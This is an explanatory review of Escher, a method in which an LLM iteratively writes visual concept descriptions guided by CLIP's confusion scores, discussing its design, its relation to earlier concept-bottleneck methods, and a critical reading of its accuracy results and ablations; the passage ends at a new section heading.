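# Escher: a visual concept library that improves itself with feedback from a vision-language model

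## Classifying images through named features, and the problem Escher addresses

Escher classifies images using short written descriptions of visible features. It is designed for classes that look alike, such as bird species or car models. A large language model (LLM), which generates text, writes the descriptions, and a vision-language model (VLM), which relates images to text, scores each image against them. When the scores suggest that the VLM confuses two classes, Escher prompts the LLM for more descriptions that would distinguish them. It repeats this over many rounds. Atharva Sehgal and Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin presented the method at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, with Patrick Yuan and Jennifer J. Sun of Cornell and Ziniu Hu and Yisong Yue of Caltech. *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues,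 2025) calls each description a concept and the stored set a concept library.

### From CLIP scores to a concept bottleneck

The VLM in most of Escher's experiments is CLIP, a model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. In each training step the model receives a batch of N true pairs, which allow N² possible pairings of an image with a text. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding u and the text embedding v:

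cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

After training, CLIP can compute this number for any image and any phrase. To classify a photograph without labelled examples, one embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a boxer" for each class and picks the class with the highest score. This works well on many tasks, but it gives only a score for each class, with no reason for the score. A bare class name can also mislead the model. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" means a dog in a collection of pet photographs, but a text encoder without that context could just as well encode it as an athlete.

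A concept-bottleneck model first scores an image against named concepts and then chooses a class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to concept values and f maps those values to a prediction. A person can therefore inspect the concept values, correct a wrong one and see whether the prediction changes. This approach required human annotation. For a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, Koh and colleagues relied on human labels for 112 features such as wing colour and beak shape. CLIP and LLMs removed the need for these labels, since an LLM can write the concepts and CLIP can score images against them with no further training.

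Sehgal and colleagues explain the idea with two pastries. A donut has a circular shape with a hole, while a beignet has a puffy texture and powdered sugar on top. Given a library C of such concepts, the model computes for each class y

f(x, y) = w_y · score(x, C)

where score(x, C) lists the VLM's scores for image x on every concept in the library, and w_y lists the weights that class y places on those concepts. The class with the largest total wins. Suppose that CLIP gives a photograph 0.19 for the hole, 0.25 for the puffy texture and 0.27 for the sugar. If the donut class puts all its weight on the hole and the beignet class divides its weight equally between the other two, the totals are 0.19 and 0.26, and the model answers "beignet". The weights for all classes together form the adapter.

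### Three ways to set the adapter

Escher works on top of existing classifiers of this kind, and the paper tests it with three. These base models differ most in how many labelled images they need to set the adapter.

CbD, short for "classification by description", needs none. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3, OpenAI's LLM, what features are useful for distinguishing a given class in a photo. A class's score is the average of CLIP's scores for its own concepts. In the adapter, a class with five concepts would give each of them a weight of one fifth and all other concepts a weight of zero. Menon and Vondrick kept the class name in each phrase, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", because many features are relative. A long tail on a mouse, for example, is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. With the version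 of CLIP that Escher mostly uses, CbD raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images, from 71.6% to 75.0%.

LaBo learns its weights from a few labelled images per class. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) generated 500 sentences per class with GPT-3, cut them into short concepts and deleted the class names. They then selected concepts for each class, favouring those that matched the training images of few classes and sets that covered varied aspects of the class. A concept that GPT-3 generated for sparrows starts with a high weight for sparrows, and training then adjusts the weights to fit the labelled images. This initialisation helps most when data are scarce. With one image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy across eleven datasets, against 51.7% for an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings. With all the training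 images, the linear classifier was slightly ahead.

LM4CV uses the full training set both to choose its concepts and to train its classifier. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted a library small enough for a person to read, partly because they had found that very large sets of LLM-written concepts classify no better than random words. They first train a fixed number of vectors to separate the classes while staying close to CLIP's text embeddings, and keep the written concept nearest to each vector. Then they train a linear layer on the scores of the remaining concepts. With 32 concepts, LM4CV reached 60.3% accuracy on the 200 species in the bird collection.

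A learned adapter can reduce the weight of a useless concept to almost nothing. CbD must weight every concept equally, so it depends much more directly on which concepts the LLM wrote.

### What the LLM is never told

Sehgal and colleagues trace the weakness of these systems to how the concepts are generated. The LLM writes concepts for each class separately, with no information about the other classes in the dataset or how the VLM scores the concepts.

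The first fault produces concepts that are true but do not help tell classes apart. In *LLMs as Visual Explainers*, Han, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) had already complained that several birds end up with the same phrase, such as "various colors". This criticism does not apply equally to all three base models. For datasets with natural groups of classes, Yan and colleagues gave the LLM a whole group at once and asked what distinguishes its members. A better prompt can therefore fix part of this fault, but only if someone knows in advance which classes belong together.

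The second fault is harder to repair in that way. *Escher* (2025) calls it decoupling on its project page and takes the argument from visual programming, in which an LLM writes code that calls ready-made vision models. The LLM writes the code as if each call would return a reliable answer, but the vision models are unreliable on real images. On this view, a concept-bottleneck model has the same problem. The LLM and the VLM were trained differently, so a phrase that describes a class correctly may still get a misleading score from the VLM.

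Menon and Vondrick had found such cases. When they searched for the images that best matched "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", two of CLIP's top ten were Chow Chows, a breed of dog. The description is accurate, and the LLM could not have predicted CLIP's response from zoological knowledge alone. In other cases the LLM is at fault. For "Vespa", which in ImageNet means the scooter, GPT-3 described a wasp, because that is what the word means in Italian. LaBo and LM4CV do use CLIP to filter concepts, but only after the LLM has finished, so they can discard a concept like the golden fur but cannot get a better one from the LLM. Escher presents decoupling as a hypothesis, and cases like these make it plausible but don't show how much decoupling reduces accuracy.

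Escher models its remedy on an exchange from iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify wildlife sightings. An experienced ecologist had posted a photograph of a lizard under the name Florida Scrub Lizard. A herpetologist replied that it was probably a Northern Curly-tailed Lizard, because the scrub lizard's genus lacks a strongly keeled tail (one with pronounced ridges on its scales). The ecologist agreed and explained that they had been looking at the colour pattern. The ecologist had lacked a feature to look for, and the herpetologist's reply supplied it.

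This comparison makes Escher's feedback seem somewhat more informative than it is. The herpetologist knew the right answer and also supplied the feature. Escher's VLM, in its second role as critic, supplies only scores from which one can guess that two classes are hard to tell apart. The LLM has to think of the feature without seeing the photograph.

### Concept libraries before Escher

The idea of a growing library came from work on equations. Chaudhuri's group studies program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, and on his home page he calls interpretability a key requirement for AI used in science. In 2024 he and Sehgal, with Arya Grayeli, Omar Costilla-Reyes and Miles Cranmer, presented LaSR in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. LaSR performs symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that fits a set of measurements.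 It builds on PySR, a program that maintains populations of candidate formulas, alters them at random, swaps parts between them and keeps those that do well.

LaSR adds an LLM to this search at three points:

1. The LLM takes over a small share of the alterations, 1% in the main experiment, with some concepts from the library in its prompt.
2. After each round the system collects the formulas with the best balance of simplicity and fit, along with the worst ones. The LLM sums up in a sentence or two what the good formulas have in common and the bad ones lack. That text joins the library as a new concept.
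3. The LLM combines existing concepts into further ones, which can guide the next round.

In a search for the formula for the electric field of a dipole, for instance, an early concept noted that sine functions appeared in the good candidates. Formally, LaSR looks for the formula π and the library C that together make

p(D | π) · p(π | C) · p(C)

as large as possible, where D is the data. The LLM stands in for the last two factors, which express how natural a formula is given the library and how natural the library is in itself. The first factor, the fit to the data, needs no model's opinion, because the system can simply run the formula. Images offer no such check on a single concept. Escher has to rely on the scores of a VLM, with all the quirks that the decoupling argument attributes to it.

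Symbolic regression is usually tested on a set of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. In their tables, Grayeli and colleagues report 72 exact solutions for LaSR and 59 for PySR, but in their introduction they report 66 for LaSR, and they do not explain the difference. In one table, the 72 is a running total. The team tried four settings of LaSR in turn, each only on the equations that the earlier settings had failed to solve, and the count rose from 67 to 69, 71 and 72. PySR gained nothing from the same procedure. The 67 comes from a single setting on all 100 equations, so it is the safer figure to compare with PySR's 59.

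An LLM may have read Feynman's equations in training. To rule this out, Grayeli and colleagues invented 41 unusual formulas that appear in no textbook, and compared how much of the variation in the test data each system's answers explained. LaSR scored 0.91, where 1 is perfect, and PySR scored 0.07. The team suggested that the same strategy might work outside symbolic regression, and Escher is an attempt to apply it to images.

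*Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) had already introduced LLM-Mutate, which evolves visual concepts from random words without giving the LLM any class names. For one class at a time, the LLM sees earlier sets of concepts, ranked by performance, and writes a new set. CLIP scores the labelled training images against it, and the system keeps the set that most reduces the classification error. On five families of plants, animals and fungi from iNaturalist, with five or six species each, accuracy averaged 50%, against 30% for CbD. When the prompt held one earlier set instead of ten, the average fell to 32%, so most of the gain came from showing the LLM a series of attempts. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 50 or 60 images per family, which would make any single comparison rough.

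Sehgal and colleagues object that LLM-Mutate treats each class in isolation and becomes impractical beyond about 20 classes. This is a fair criticism of its prompts and cost, since every class needs its own series of LLM calls. It is less fair about the scoring, because LLM-Mutate rates each class's concepts separately only in a preparatory stage and afterwards judges every new set by the error over all the classes in the family.

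The Escher paper describes the work as, to its authors' knowledge, the "first application of concept library learning to real-world visual tasks". That may well be true if "concept library learning" means the particular scheme that LaSR introduced. But Escher was not the first method to improve visual concepts with feedback from a VLM. LLM-Mutate is one precedent, and the method of Han and colleagues, from November 2023, is a closer one. It gives the LLM a list of the classes that CLIP confuses, counting near misses as well as outright errors, and records which concepts helped or harmed in earlier rounds. The Escher paper does not cite it. Han's method needs labelled images for its feedback because it counts confusions against the true class of each photograph. Escher can estimate confusions from the VLM's scores alone, and it can add its concepts to classifiers with a learned adapter as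 well as to those that take a plain average.

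## How Escher builds its concept library

Escher searches jointly for a library of concepts, C, and the weights, w, that turn concept scores into class scores. To classify, it picks the class y with the largest weighted sum of concept scores, w_y · score(x, C), as its base models do.

Earlier concept-bottleneck models settle on a library and then adjust only the weights. Sehgal and colleagues let both vary and look for the combination that is most probable given the images D:

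w*, C* = argmax p(D | w) · p(w | C) · p(C)

This is LaSR's objective with the weights w in place of the formula π. The factor p(C) still measures how natural the library is, p(w | C) now measures how plausible the weights are for that library, and p(D | w) measures how well the resulting classifier fits the images.

Escher calculates only the fit, p(D | w), and never assigns numerical values to p(w | C) or p(C). With a learned adapter, training improves the fit by lowering the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability. With CbD, Escher doesn't calculate the fit either, because the weights follow a fixed rule and there are no labels to fit. The paper assumes that an LLM can stand in for p(w | C) and p(C), so whatever concepts the LLM proposes count as probable. It also assumes that the VLM is well calibrated, meaning that its scores reflect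 how likely it is to be right.

This is much looser than in *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), which the paper cites on the theory of such loops. DreamCoder writes programs and collects reusable code in a library. It can calculate every factor in its objective. It checks a program by running it and rates a library by its description length, with shorter libraries counting as more probable. It adds code to the library only as long as doing so increases the objective. Escher never checks whether a new concept increases p(D | w) · p(w | C) · p(C), and it could not without numbers for the last two factors. The formula gives a reason to alternate between fitting weights and improving concepts, but it does not guarantee that the process converges or that each round improves on the one before. Sehgal and colleagues describe convergence only as an ideal, in which concepts and feedback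 improve each other. In practice Escher stops after a fixed number of rounds, 60 in the main experiments.

### One round of the loop

The algorithm needs the class names, a set of images and a VLM. It runs as follows:

1. Before the first round, the LLM lists concepts for each class from the class name alone, as in CbD.
2. Escher fits the adapter to the current library or, in the case of CbD, simply updates the equal weights.
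3. The classifier scores every validation image for every class.
4. From these scores, Escher estimates how often the classifier confuses each pair of classes, and stores the estimates in a history for each pair.
5. It draws K pairs at random, favouring those with high confusion and penalising those that have come up often before.
6. For each of these pairs, it prompts the LLM for features that would tell the two classes apart.
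7. It adds the new features to the lists of the two classes and to the history of the pair. The next round begins at step 2.

The initial lists can be nearly useless for telling closely related species apart. In a sample from *Escher*'s code repository, the LLM describes both the black-footed albatross and the Laysan albatross as a large seabird with a white head, long narrow wings and a hooked beak.

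The random draw in step 5 keeps the number of LLM calls manageable. The 200 species in the bird collection form 19,900 pairs, and the main experiments process 50 of them per round. The penalty for repeats guards against pairs that the VLM cannot separate whatever the LLM writes. Sehgal and colleagues print no formula for it, but they describe it as exponential and note that a setting of γ = 1/30 halves a pair's value after 30 repeats. That corresponds to a sampling weight of

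r · 2^(−γn)

where r is the estimated confusion and n the number of repeats. The penalty is therefore gentle. A pair that came up in every one of the 60 rounds would still have about a quarter of its original weight at the end.

As printed, the algorithm adds concepts and never deletes any. (Read literally, the last line of the loop would undo each round by restoring the old library, but this is presumably a mistake.) Unlike LLM-Mutate, Escher keeps every concept the LLM suggests without testing it. This does little harm with a learned adapter, which can give a poor concept little or no weight, but under CbD the concept counts in full for the rest of the run.

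Escher's library seems to be smaller than the pseudocode implies. Each LLM query typically adds two to five concepts, so 50 pairs a round would add between 6,000 and 15,000 concepts in 60 rounds. Yet Sehgal and colleagues used 3,810 concepts for a comparison library meant to match the size of Escher's. Perhaps the LLM often repeats concepts already in the set, which adds nothing, or the code may limit the library in some way that the pseudocode leaves out.

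### Estimating confusion without labels

Counting how often the classifier mistakes one class for another requires labelled images. Escher's main substitute is top-k pseudo-confusion. For each image, it ranks the classes by score, keeps the top k (three in the main experiments) and adds one to the count of every pair among them. If the top three for a photograph are the California gull, the slaty-backed gull and the herring gull, the count for each of the three pairs rises by one. According to the project page of *Escher*, a VLM that keeps ranking two classes together is probably confused between them. But the counts rise by the same amount whether the top class scores slightly or far above the others, and whether or not it is correct.

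An alternative is Pearson correlation, which compares the scores of two classes across all the images:

r_ij = Σ (s_ni − m_i)(s_nj − m_j) / √[ Σ (s_ni − m_i)² · Σ (s_nj − m_j)² ]

Here s_ni is the score of image n for class i, m_i is the average score for that class, and the sums run over the images. A value of 1 means the two scores rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means they have no linear relation.

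In their appendix, Sehgal and colleagues print both measures beside the true errors for the ten bird species that the classifier handles worst. Three pairs of lookalikes show how far the measures can be trusted:

| Pair | Top-k count | Pearson correlation | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California gull and slaty-backed gull | 126 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Fish crow and American crow | 125 | 0.93 | 10 |
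| Common tern and Forster's tern | 112 | 0.74 | 14 |

The gulls have the highest top-k count and the fewest mistakes. Pearson correlation singles out the crows but gives the gulls and the terns the same value, although the classifier mixes up the terns seven times as often as the gulls. Both measures are symmetric, so they don't show the direction of the errors. The classifier labeled nine fish crows as American crows but only one American crow as a fish crow.

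The appendix contains a similar case from a collection of food photographs. Chocolate mousse and cheesecake appear together in the top ranks 582 times, with three mistakes between them, while chocolate mousse and chocolate cake appear together there 506 times, with 31 mistakes. Pearson correlation does better here, at about 0 for the first pair and 0.12 for the second.

Sehgal and colleagues conclude that their estimates closely match the true confusions, apart from some oversensitivity. This is fair for finding lookalikes. Crows and gulls, for example, never share the top ranks, so the LLM receives plausible pairs. Among the lookalikes, however, the count measures similarity more than error, and Escher can use many queries on classes the classifier already separates well.

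This limitation is hard to avoid with CbD, which has no labels. LM4CV trains on a fully labelled dataset, so Escher could count real mistakes without extra labelling. The paper lists this as an option, but it compares only label-free confusion measures, of which top-k gave the best accuracy.

### What the LLM reads

The paper illustrates its prompt with a porcupine and a beaver. The prompt describes the LLM's task, which is to suggest visual features that distinguish two objects, and lists the current concepts for both animals. The new concepts must be short and must not repeat the old ones. The LLM must return its reasoning and its features in separate fields. The sample reply gives the features "Sharp quills" and "Webbed hind feet", with the reasoning that porcupines use their quills for defence and beavers have feet adapted for swimming.

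Without a separate field for reasoning, the LLM tends to write its explanation into the concept, which then exceeds the length that CLIP's text network accepts and stops the loop. However, the printed format puts the features of both animals in a single list without marking which animal each belongs to, although the algorithm needs separate additions for the two classes. Under CbD, wrongly assigning webbed hind feet to the porcupine would be a serious error.

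If the same pair comes up again, the prompt also contains the earlier exchange and a line of feedback. Sehgal and colleagues call this history conditioning and took the idea from program synthesis, where an LLM can improve its code after seeing what happened when the code ran. Pairs often need several attempts because CLIP may respond poorly to a sensible phrase, or a feature that separates two classes may bring one of them closer to a third. Without the history, the LLM would probably propose the same features again.

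The feedback line gives the LLM a figure for "the misprediction rate between a porcupine and a beaver", but the number that Escher fills in is a normalised correlation coefficient, which can differ greatly from the error rate. The two gull species have a correlation of 0.74, yet the classifier misidentified only two (11%) of the 18 gull photographs that it assigned to either species. Normalising the correlation may change the figure, but it does not turn it into an error rate.

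The wrong name may not matter much if the LLM mainly uses whether the number rises or falls. But the number covers the pair as a whole, so the LLM cannot use it to identify which of its phrases helped. The number can also change because Escher has since added concepts to other classes and refitted the adapter. The history is more reliable as a record of which phrases the LLM has already tried than as a measure of how well they worked.

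### How one concept can change the answer

An invented example shows the arithmetic under CbD. Suppose that a photograph shows class A, and that each of two classes has three concepts. CLIP gives the concepts of class A scores of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.20, and those of class B scores of 0.22, 0.22 and 0.205. The averages are 0.21 and 0.215, so the classifier wrongly answers B. Both classes rank near the top, Escher selects the pair, and the LLM writes one new concept for each class. The new concept for A scores 0.26 on the photograph and the new one for B scores 0.19:

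| | Average before | New concept | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.2225 |
| Class B | 0.215 | 0.19 | 0.209 |

The classifier now predicts A. The small margins are realistic. For a photograph of a Hyundai hatchback, Sehgal and colleagues show scores between 0.207 and 0.227 for individual concepts of the correct class, with a class average of 0.2088.

The new concept for A helps only if it scores lower on photographs of B. If it scored 0.26 on those as well, it would favour A on photographs of both classes, and some photographs of B could be misclassified as A. Under CbD, each new concept also has less influence than those before it, because Escher never deletes concepts. If each class had started with 20 concepts and the same averages, the same two additions would have brought the averages to 0.2124 and 0.2138, and the answer would still have been B.

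### What carries over from LaSR

Escher takes its objective and its alternating loop from LaSR. It fits the adapter while the concepts stay fixed, then uses the scores to choose pairs for the LLM, much as LaSR alternates between improving formulas and writing concepts.

Escher's library differs from LaSR's, where a concept is a general observation that can guide the search for any later formula. Escher has no step that abstracts or combines such observations. It files each concept under a class and generates each new one to distinguish a particular pair of classes. If bill length separated a dozen pairs of birds, Escher would have to rediscover this for each pair, because it has nowhere to store the general lesson that bill length is worth checking.

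In this respect, Escher's library is more like a set of growing lists than like DreamCoder's library. DreamCoder's routine for sorting numbers, for instance, calls a stored function that finds the nth largest number, which itself calls simpler stored functions. Some sharing does happen when Escher's adapter is learned, since the adapter can use a concept written for one species as evidence for or against any other. But this sharing takes place in the adapter's weights, and the LLM is given only the lists for the two classes it is working on.

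LaSR shares one of Escher's weaknesses. Grayeli and colleagues found it difficult to measure the quality of combined concepts, so they kept them all. They warn that a concept may help only because of quirks in the model or the data.

### Running costs

Sehgal and colleagues ran their Escher experiments on a server with ten graphics cards, but they could also replicate them on a single card with 12 GB of memory. Each round uses about 100 LLM queries and takes 2 to 15 minutes, so 60 rounds take 2 to 15 hours. Most of the time goes into fitting the adapter, while the queries can run in parallel and finish in a minute or two.

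Queries get longer as the run goes on because they include the history. A query starts at roughly 500 tokens (the word fragments that an LLM processes), and each history entry adds about 100. Sehgal and colleagues estimate a total of 12.8 million tokens for 50 rounds.

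## What the accuracy experiments show

Sehgal and colleagues tested Escher on seven standard image collections. CUB, described earlier, covers 200 bird species, and NABirds covers more than 400, sometimes with males and females as separate classes. Food101 shows dishes, three other collections show flowers, pets and car models respectively, and CIFAR-100 has very small pictures from 100 everyday classes. In the main experiments, Escher runs for 60 rounds with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the LLM and ViT-L/14, the largest version of CLIP that the team used, as the VLM. The experiments measure top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the correct class gets the highest score.

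Each experiment compares a base model before and after Escher enlarges its library. The team did not run LLM-Mutate or any other method that improves concepts through feedback, so the results cannot show whether Escher is better than the methods most similar to it.

### Results with the three base models

Each pair in the table gives the base model's accuracy, then its accuracy with Escher. The last column gives CLIP's accuracy using class names alone.

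| Dataset | LM4CV (full training set) | LaBo (8 images per class) | LaBo (16 images per class) | CbD (no labels) | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.48 → 89.63 | 74.23 → 73.62 | 77.67 → 77.23 | 76.20 → 77.80 | 73.30 |
| CUB | 63.26 → 83.17 | 72.78 → 73.37 | 78.75 → 78.79 | 62.00 → 63.33 | 64.83 |
| Food101 | 94.77 → 94.90 | 87.02 → 86.10 | 88.49 → 88.50 | 93.11 → 93.58 | 92.51 |
| NABirds | 76.58 → 78.21 | not tested | not tested | 53.61 → 54.30 | 53.53 |
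| Flowers | 94.80 → 96.86 | 95.66 → 95.37 | 97.69 → 97.80 | 79.41 → 81.37 | 74.51 |
| Pets | 92.50 → 92.86 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Cars | 86.84 → 93.76 | 75.07 → 75.99 | 81.48 → 82.56 | 75.65 → 77.14 | 74.53 |

Escher raises accuracy with LM4CV on all seven datasets, by amounts ranging from 0.13 points on Food101 to 19.91 on CUB. The gain is more than about two points only on CUB, Cars and CIFAR-100.

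Adding Escher to LaBo makes little difference to accuracy. With eight images per class, accuracy falls on three of the five datasets, and the average change is −0.06 points. With 16, it falls on one dataset, and the average change is +0.16 points. Sehgal and colleagues call these results mixed. They suggest that LaBo's scores may be poorly calibrated and that its adapter may overfit the few labelled images, but they did not test either explanation.

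*Escher* improved LM4CV's accuracy in all of the main experiments, but it lowered LaBo's accuracy in four of ten comparisons. The project page's claim that the method improved the underlying classifier "in all cases" is therefore not true of LaBo.

With CbD, Escher improves accuracy by about 0.5 to 2 points. On CUB, this is still less accurate than giving CLIP only the species names, which scores 64.83%. The original CbD descriptions lower this to 62.00%, and Escher recovers about half of the loss. The team attributes the smaller gains under CbD to CLIP's raw scores, which are less well calibrated than a trained adapter's and so give a noisier signal about which classes to work on. Another likely reason is that CbD gives every new concept full weight, whether or not it helps.

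### A low baseline on CUB

The gain of almost 20 points on CUB is the most striking result in the paper, but the baseline is surprisingly low. Sehgal and colleagues repeated the LM4CV experiments on five datasets with two smaller versions of CLIP, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and with concepts from Llama 3.3 70B, an LLM from Meta. On four of the five, LM4CV without Escher does worse as CLIP gets smaller, as expected. On CUB, however, it scores 63.26% with the largest CLIP, 70.90% with ViT-B/16 and 63.62% with ViT-B/32. Llama may have written better bird concepts than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it would be odd if that outweighed the advantage of a much stronger VLM.

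Other results also suggest that 63.26% is too low. Yan and colleagues, who developed LM4CV, reported 74.99% on CUB with the same version of CLIP and only 32 concepts. In Escher's experiments, LaBo reaches 78.75% with 16 labelled images per species, about half as many training images as LM4CV had.

Escher's 83.17% is about eight points higher than 74.99% and a little over four points higher than LaBo's score. These comparisons are rough because the concepts and training procedures differ. In the ViT-B/16 experiment, which keeps both the same, Escher raises accuracy from 70.90% to 77.17%, a gain of 6.27 points. With ViT-B/32, the gain is 4.02 points. Escher therefore seems to help LM4CV on CUB, but by about four to eight points rather than 20.

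The baseline may be low because it had too little training. LM4CV trained for the same number of steps "per iteration" with and without Escher, and the pseudocode passes the fitted weights from each iteration to the next. The project page of *Escher* describes the baseline as the classifier in its first iteration. If both descriptions are accurate, the adapter in the Escher run had up to 60 times as many training steps as the baseline, and some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than better concepts.

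Any extra training in the Escher run would matter only if the LM4CV baseline was still improving when its training stopped. Yan and colleagues trained LM4CV for up to 5,000 passes through the data, stopping early once it no longer improved, and Sehgal's team followed LM4CV's suggested settings where possible. It is also unclear how the weights carry over, since a larger library needs a larger adapter. Training LM4CV on its original concepts for as many steps as the whole Escher run would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include this control.

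The baselines for Cars and CIFAR-100 look normal, but Escher's gains on both nearly disappear with the smaller models. On Cars, the gain drops from 6.92 points to 0.95 with ViT-B/16 and 0.02 with ViT-B/32. On CIFAR-100, it drops from 5.15 points to 0.37 and 0.21. The gains on NABirds are steadier, at 1.63, 2.02 and 1.25 points. A weaker critic may explain the drops, since the team had expected one to give a weaker learning signal. But they changed the LLM and the VLM at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which change reduced the gains.

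### More concepts or better concepts

Escher makes many more LLM calls than its base models and ends up with a larger library. To check whether size alone explains the gains, Sehgal and colleagues gave LM4CV three times as many concepts per class, written by the same LLM without feedback. This raised accuracy on CUB from 63.26% to 66.09% and on CIFAR-100 from 84.48% to 86.91%. Accuracy did not change on Food101 and Cars, and it fell slightly on NABirds, Flowers and Pets.

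Escher beats this control on all seven datasets, though on CIFAR-100 the extra concepts alone account for almost half of Escher's gain. The team concludes that feedback from the VLM is "essential" to Escher's performance, but this comparison cannot establish that, because the control lacks the pairwise prompts, the history and the repeated refitting of the adapter as well as the critic.

Two further ablations help to separate these differences. In one, the team removed the history from the prompt but kept the critic. In the other, they removed the history and also replaced the critic's scores with random numbers, so that Escher picked its pairs more or less at random. The LLM still received two class names and a request for distinguishing features. The table sets both beside the control with extra concepts:

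| Dataset | LM4CV | Three times the concepts | Random pairs, no history | Critic's pairs, no history | Full Escher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.48 | 86.91 | 86.76 | 86.73 | 89.63 |
| CUB | 63.26 | 66.09 | 82.41 | 81.58 | 83.17 |
| Food101 | 94.77 | 94.77 | 94.95 | 94.97 | 94.97 |
| NABirds | 76.58 | 76.28 | 77.29 | 77.35 | 78.21 |
| Flowers | 94.80 | 94.51 | 96.08 | 96.86 | 96.86 |
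| Cars | 86.84 | 86.84 | 88.12 | 88.09 | 93.76 |

The random version does worse than full Escher on every dataset. Sehgal and colleagues conclude from this that the critic improves performance in all cases. But the random version also lacks the history, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the critic and the history.

Only a comparison of the two versions without history isolates the critic, and in that comparison choosing pairs with the VLM was no better than choosing them at random. Random pairs did slightly better on CIFAR-100, CUB and Cars, and slightly worse on Food101, NABirds and Flowers. Averaged over the six datasets, random pairs led by 0.005 points.

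On CUB, Escher gains 19.91 points, and a version that uses random pairs and no history gains 19.15. That version also scores 16 points higher than LM4CV with three times as many ordinary concepts, a difference that must come from something other than the critic and the history. It could come from the prompt, since asking for a comparison of two species may produce more useful features than asking for a description of one, or from the additional training over many rounds. The published experiments cannot separate these two explanations, although the low baseline makes the additional training hard to dismiss.

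The strongest evidence for Escher's full loop comes from the Cars dataset. Using random pairs without history raises accuracy by only 1.28 points there, and adding the critic and history raises it by another 5.64. The same two additions raise accuracy by 2.87 points on CIFAR-100 and by less than one point on each of the other four datasets.

#### The missing combination

Removing the history while keeping the critic lowers accuracy by 5.67 points on Cars and 2.90 on CIFAR-100, so the history clearly matters in those runs. It is unknown whether the history helps without the critic, because no run combines the history with a random critic. If such a run matched full Escher, the critic would be unnecessary, and if it did no better than random pairs without history, the two parts would work only in combination.

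There is reason to expect that they do depend on each other, because the history matters only when a pair is selected again, and random selection seldom repeats a pair. With 50 random pairs per round, only about 7% of the selections over 60 rounds would be repeats on CUB, which has 19,900 pairs, and about 25% on CIFAR-100, which has 4,950. A working critic keeps selecting the same lookalikes, which gives the LLM a chance to improve on its earlier suggestions. If so, the critic helps mainly by concentrating effort on a few pairs rather than by finding the right pair on the first attempt. This fits the results for Cars, but the paper does not test it.

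Accuracy also depends on how Escher turns the VLM's scores into an estimate of confusion. Sehgal and colleagues tested three alternatives to top-k pseudo-confusion on five datasets: Pearson correlation; PCA with correlation, which first reduces the scores to their main directions of variation; and earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to shift to match another. All three did worse than top-k on every dataset. On CUB, for example, Pearson correlation reached 75.13%, compared with 83.17% for top-k.

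In the team's own results, random pairs without history beat all three alternatives on all five datasets, often by small margins, though the team does not make this comparison. The alternatives ran with settings chosen for top-k, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Even so, choosing pairs by a plausible measure of confusion can apparently be worse than choosing them at random. One possible reason is that random selection spreads new concepts over many classes, while a flawed measure can direct most queries to a few pairs that don't need new concepts.

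### How many images the CbD gains represent

Another problem with the small gains under CbD is that they seem to have been measured on only a fraction of the usual test sets. The paper does not give the number of test images, but the percentages allow an estimate. The Flowers dataset has 102 classes, and every CbD and CLIP score on it with ViT-L/14 corresponds to a whole number of images out of 102. The scores for CUB similarly fit 600 images, and those for CIFAR-100 fit 1,000. For CUB and CIFAR-100, that is about a tenth of the usual test set, and for Flowers it is less than 2%. The LM4CV scores on CUB fit the full test set of 5,794 images but not a set of 600.

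This is an inference from rounded percentages, but a fairly strong one because so many scores fit. The sample commands for LM4CV in *Escher*'s code repository set an option called "subselect" to −1, which in many programs means "no limit". If this option limits the number of images, the setting would agree with the use of the full test set in the LM4CV experiments. But the name could equally refer to a selection of concepts, and the commands differ from the paper in other settings, with 100 rounds instead of 60 and a k of 10 instead of 3.

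If the estimate is right, the CbD gains amount to very few photographs:

| Dataset | Estimated test images | Gain in points | Additional images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 1.96 | 2 |
| CUB | 600 | 1.33 | 8 |
| Cars | 805 | 1.49 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 1.60 | 16 |

The gain on Flowers is then weak evidence, no stronger than a coin landing heads twice in a row. On CUB, a score of about 63% on 600 images has a margin of error of about four points. Comparing methods on the same images is more precise, but how much more depends on how many images Escher newly classified correctly and how many it newly got wrong, and the paper reports only the totals.

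The consistency of the gains is more convincing than their size. CbD improves on all six datasets with ViT-L/14. If gains and losses were equally likely, this would happen by chance one time in 64. With the two smaller versions of CLIP, CbD improves in seven of ten comparisons and never gets worse.

The other three comparisons are exact ties, which is suspicious. CbD scores 56.16% on CUB and 45.25% on NABirds with ViT-B/16, and 41.48% on NABirds with ViT-B/32, both before and after Escher. Every new concept changes the class scores under CbD, so it would be surprising if 60 rounds left the accuracy exactly the same in three cases. Perhaps the team reported the best round of each run, including the starting point. A CbD score could then never fall below its baseline, and the lack of losses would be much weaker evidence that Escher helps.

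### Starting from a smaller library

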